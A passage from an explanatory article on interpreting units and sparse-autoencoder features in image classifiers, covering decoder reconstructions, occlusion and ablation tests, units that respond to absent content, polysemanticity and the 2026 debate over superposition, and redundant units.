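| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to the other two kinds of image improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. Ordinary photographs with low activation helped more than reconstructions in every combination, by up to 6.9 points when added to the top images, and they need no decoder. In a smaller test, reconstructions stopped helping when the model had to put all the evidence into one sentence (67.1 percent with them and 67.3 without).

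The benchmark leaves out features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background. This probably excludes "Elsewhere" features and many others with misleading maps, so the results apply mainly to features already active on the object.

### What the decoder adds to the picture

A reconstruction depends on two networks, and a change in it may come from the decoder, which was trained to draw images from unedited tokens. If birds with white tails usually have black wingtips, the decoder might draw both when an edit strengthens the white-tail feature. This would reintroduce the correlation that the edit was meant to remove.

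Gu and colleagues measured part of this problem by feeding each edited image back into the original network and checking whether the feature had changed as intended. For single patch features, it moved in the right direction 64.4 percent of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. In roughly a third of cases, the image showed a change that didn't affect the feature as intended. They attribute these failures to limitations of both the SAE and the decoder.

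Class-token features did better, at 87.0 percent. The decoder accepts only patch tokens, so RecSAEI traces a class-token feature back to the patch features that support it and edits a combination of them. In the bird examples, the strongest supporting feature was an "Elsewhere" feature. Much of the effect was still lost when the edited tokens were decoded into an image and the image was encoded again. In one setting, an edit raised the target by 99.8 inside the network but by only 33.9 after re-encoding. An equally large edit that followed the gradient raised it by 342.5 inside the network but lowered it by 18.5 after re-encoding, because the image had collapsed.

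The test with real photographs gives some protection against misleading reconstructions, which should lower accuracy there, as they did on ImageNet. But it can't show which details of a particular picture to trust. Running the same edit through a second decoder would help, as would comparing it with an edit of the same size in a random direction. The most direct check is to recolour the tail in an ordinary photograph and measure the feature's activation, which doesn't require the decoder.

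### Blurring the region or removing the feature

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared interventions on the image with interventions on the feature. The network, which recognises aircraft, is convolutional and doesn't use attention, but the comparison applies to SAE features in any network. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most.

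| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 random patches | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at its patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

The regions clearly matter to the classifier, but the individual features account for little of their effect. Removing a feature everywhere had about 2 percent of the effect of blurring the larger region. Blurring disturbs every feature in the area, while the ablation removes one of 8,192, and others may carry the same information. An occlusion map for an SAE feature is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on that feature, even when covering the region changes the prediction.

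The SAE may also have split one piece of content among several features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. A standard SAE scattered each shape across several directions, and its best match for a shape explained about 53 percent of that shape's variation. Methods that group directions into blocks explained 93 to 97 percent. In DINOv3, most blocks needed two to four dimensions, and some represented things like lighting and shadow.

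Splitting one property across several features would distort an occlusion map. Suppose two features together represent the direction of the light, with activations of 3 and 4, and covering a lamp changes them to 4 and 3. The second feature's map would show a drop of 1, as if the lamp contained what that feature detects, while the first feature's map would show a rise of 1. Their combined strength, √(3² + 4²) = 5, would not change. Recording both features together would show that the network still represents the light equally strongly, but as coming from a different direction.

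## What do activation patterns fail to reveal about a unit?

Some units are active partly because something is missing from the picture, and a sliding patch can cover only what is there.

### Units that respond to absence

Suppose a unit computes

A = ReLU(stripes − 2 × water)

Here "stripes" and "water" are the activations of two units in the layer below, and ReLU is the step that sets negative totals to zero. With invented numbers:

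| Photograph | Stripes | Water | Total before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on dry grass | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Zebra beside a small pool | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Striped fish | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |

In the photograph of the zebra on grass, covering the stripes lowers the activation by 4, and covering anything else has no effect. The occlusion map is accurate, but it suggests that the unit simply detects stripes. The other top-activating images would support that interpretation. None of them contains water, but they also lack thousands of other things, so nobody would have a reason to notice that water is missing.

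Water lowers the unit's input, but this effect appears only in photographs that activate the unit less. Covering the small pool raises the activation from 2 to 4. In the fish photograph, hiding a third of the water raises the total before ReLU from −2 to 0, but the activation stays at 0, so a map of the activation made with small patches is blank.

A unit that computes ReLU(3 − 2 × water) is even harder to interpret. Its activation is 3 on every image without water, so its top images have nothing visible in common, and their occlusion maps are all blank.

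Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an image x, if

A(x with the concept) < A(x without the concept)

A network can form such a unit by combining a negative weight on a unit that detects the concept with a source of positive activation. In the two examples, the stripes and the constant 3 provide the positive activation. The definition covers any content that lowers the activation, whether or not the suppression is useful to the network.

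Their first remedy is to look for the images or patches on which the unit has its lowest value before ReLU. For the zebra unit, these would show lakes. The second, non-target attribution, computes a heat map for one class on images of other classes. A map of the "zebra" score on a photograph of a fish should give the water a negative value. For a hidden unit, this means making maps on varied images as well as on those that activate it most.

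Hesse and colleagues tried both remedies on a tiny network trained to classify images by whether they contain a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" weighted red and blue pixels positively and green pixels negatively. An ordinary heat map highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which can't distinguish the classes because they appear in both. The non-target map marked the green pixel as negative. Adding a green pixel to images without one confirmed this effect directly, lowering the output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average.

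### Suppressing patches in ImageNet classifiers

To test larger networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activate each channel in the last convolutional layer. They pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner and recorded the channel's mean activation.

| Pasted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that activates the channel most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
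| One that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the mean by 65 percent in VGG19 and 81 percent in ResNet-50, compared with a random patch. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. The effect was much smaller in the middle of ResNet-50.

These figures show that nearly every channel has some content that lowers its mean, but that content may not weaken the channel's response to the rest of the photograph, because the mean includes negative values from the corner itself. Suppose a map has 49 positions with a mean of 3, and the patch changes four corner positions from 0 to −20. The mean falls to 1.4 even if the response to the dog in the centre is unchanged. Recording the original peak as well would distinguish a weaker response to the photograph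 from negative values in the corner.

The experiment also included labels such as "water but not blue", which an earlier method assigns by comparing a unit's active regions with concepts marked in the images. The VGG19 channels responded almost the same when the concept after the "not" was pasted in (2.51) as when a random patch was (2.53). A "not" in such a label means only that the active region and the concept seldom overlap, which can happen even if the concept does not suppress the unit.

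Hesse and colleagues suggest that absences help a classifier tell similar classes apart. For example, one channel that supports "Border collie" had its lowest values on patches showing Leonbergers, another breed. They illustrated the pattern with three channels and hand-picked three of the eight lowest patches for each, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

They also tested whether suppression changes the network's predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activate it least along the border. This changed 84 percent of the predictions, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But the patches can also change a prediction by adding evidence for another class, as a patch of Leonberger fur does for "Leonberger". When they prevented the patches from raising any unit's activation, the figures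 fell to 8.2 percent and 3.5 percent. Suppression alone therefore affects predictions, but it accounts for only a small part of the 84 percent.

### A second meaning below the top images

A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated kinds of content, but its top-activating images may show only one of them. Suppose a unit activates only on 1,000 photographs of cat faces, with activations between 8 and 12, and 4,000 photographs of car fronts, with activations between 4 and 6. The top 60 images all show cats, and occlusion maps correctly mark the cats' faces, but 80 percent of the images that activate the unit show cars.

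Looking at more of the top images doesn't reveal the cars until the 1,001st image. Sampling up to ten images from each of six activation bands (0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on) reveals them in the third band, using at most 60 images. Each band then needs its own occlusion maps, because a map of a cat doesn't show which part of a car activates the unit. Negative activations may correspond to other concepts. Hesse and colleagues examined the eight least activating patches for each of two ResNet-50 channels and found several different concepts in each set.

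Even if the images that activate a unit weakly show different content from those that activate it strongly, the unit isn't necessarily polysemantic. A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical unit whose activation rises when a physical system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. The unit tracks only entropy, but someone who didn't know the concept would call it polysemantic.

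### The 2026 dispute

In the older view, units commonly mix unrelated content because networks need to represent more features than they have units, an explanation known as superposition. Sharing a unit does little harm if the two kinds of content rarely appear together, but if a unit responds to both cats and cars, a cat sitting on a car would cause confusion. Gale and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this reasoning, in which memory networks trained to recall several words at once developed units dedicated to single letters or words, while networks trained on one item at a time did not.

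Surveys of language models also supported the older view. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median score was 0. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

Cammarata now argues that the field misread its main examples. According to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026), he believes the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape found in both. Patch tests could check this. If he is right, a plain V on a neutral background should activate the unit, and removing the V from a cat's face while leaving the eyes and fur should lower its activation. If other V shapes, such as shirt collars, do not activate the unit, the explanation is at best incomplete.

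The other main example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units, supposedly so that later units could recover it. Cammarata says that no later unit uses that combination, and that nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He also trained his repaired version of InceptionV1 at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. When the network had fewer units, they covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

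Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He attributes most such cases to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

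Shone and Dunlap defend neurons by looking at what they add to the model's output. They accept that a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, but in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A gallery of activating inputs can therefore make a neuron's contribution look more mixed than it is.

Weak activations may also matter less than their number suggests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one language model at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that most neurons have a single role or one that is far more important than the rest, though some are genuinely polysemantic. If vision units behave similarly, researchers could often ignore a second meaning at very low activations. But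 they probably could not ignore the cars in the example above, because activations of 4 to 6 may be among a unit's strongest few percent on ordinary images.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 language models with the same 2.9 percent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per word or word fragment. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining one prediction of a large model may involve a great many of them. The post doesn't test the 90 percent estimate.

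Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two views and expects networks to compress features into shared directions in the vector passed between layers, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Others are more sceptical of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

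The repaired InceptionV1 is good evidence that a vision classifier can work without mixing unrelated content in its units, but we can infer little from it about classifiers that nobody has repaired. Cammarata notes that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers. The percentages from language models don't establish whether unrepaired vision classifiers mix unrelated content either. Someone studying a unit in an existing image classifier still has to examine images that activate it less strongly than its top images do.

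### Content that always appears together

If two things appear together in every photograph, a unit's activations alone can't show which of them it responds to. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(ak + bm), where k and m indicate the presence of a keyboard and a monitor. If the two always appear together in a dataset of desks, k and m are always equal, so we can infer only the sum of a and b.

| Unit | Both visible | Keyboard only | Monitor only |
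|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3k) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(3m) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(5k − 2m) | 3 | 5 | 0 |

All three units have the same top images and the same activation on each. Occlusion can distinguish the units because the keyboard and the monitor occupy different parts of the picture. But separating properties that share a location, such as colour and texture, requires edited or generated images.

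An experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows what happens when one combination is missing from training. In a well-known collection of skin photographs, harmless growths often appear beside colourful patches. They exaggerated this by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained classifiers with and without a penalty that discourages reliance on the patch's pixels. These are the shares of images classified correctly:

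| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign score | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The usual penalty applies only to the score for the correct class. It seems to work well on images without patches, where average accuracy is 77 percent, compared with 81 percent for a network trained without any patches. The network depends less on the patch to recognise benign growths. However, adding malignant images with a patch, which never occur in the training set, shows that the network still treats a missing patch as evidence of malignancy.

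Penalising both scores reduces this second effect and raises accuracy on images without patches to 81 percent. The network still misclassifies 57 percent of malignant growths when the patch appears beside them, compared with 12 percent without it, so Hesse and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the penalty removes the bias.

### Responding to content without using it

A unit's strong response to some content doesn't mean that the network uses the response. In the simplest case, a unit's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by a weight. A unit with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 contributes 2, which is 20 times as much, even though its activation map would be less striking.

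A unit's weight for a class can also be negative. A unit that detects a spaniel's snout might raise the score for "Sussex spaniel" and lower the score for "Irish setter". Covering the snout changes the unit's activation by the same amount in either case, so an occlusion map of the unit can't show whether it raises or lowers a class's score.

In deeper networks, a unit's contributions pass through several layers and may cancel out before they reach the output. No single weight gives the unit's final effect, so the researcher needs to ablate the unit to measure it.

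### Redundant units

Ablating one unit can have no effect for two quite different reasons. The network may not use it, or other units may do the same job. Suppose two dog units, a and b, each have an activation of 5, and a later unit computes

L = min(5, a + b)

A third unit, c, also responds to dogs, but L gives it no weight.

| Units set to zero | L |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| a | 5 |
| b | 5 |
| c | 5 |
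| a and c | 5 |
| a and b | 0 |

The single ablations make all three units look unimportant. Only removing a and b together shows that L depends on them. Sliding a patch over an image has the same problem when a unit needs either an eye or a snout, because covering one leaves the other visible.

A unit can also seem redundant because the researcher measures only whether the answer changes. Suppose "beagle" scores 12, the next class scores 7, and four units each add 2 to the beagle score. Removing one unit lowers the beagle score to 10, which is still the highest, so the answer stays the same. It changes only when the researcher removes a third unit and the score falls to 6. No other unit compensates for the missing ones, and recording the beagle score would show the loss after the first removal.

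Testing every combination is impractical because a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and more than 2.7 million groups of three. A more practical method is to group units that are active on similar images or have similar outgoing weights, remove each group, and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size. Setting the whole group to zero and then restoring one unit at a time shows which units are enough by themselves. In the example, restoring either a or b brings L back to 5, while restoring c does not change L.

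A job spread over many units can still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. No comparable result for vision units is as broad, although the four scene units that together support "ski resort" (snow, mountains, houses and trees) are a similar case.

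Occlusion can help reveal redundancy. If unit a responds to a dog's eyes and unit b to its snout, removing a from the network has no effect on L when both are visible. When the snout is covered, b is inactive, and removing a lowers L from 5 to 0. An ablation study that uses only unoccluded photographs would therefore miss units that matter only when part of the object is hidden.
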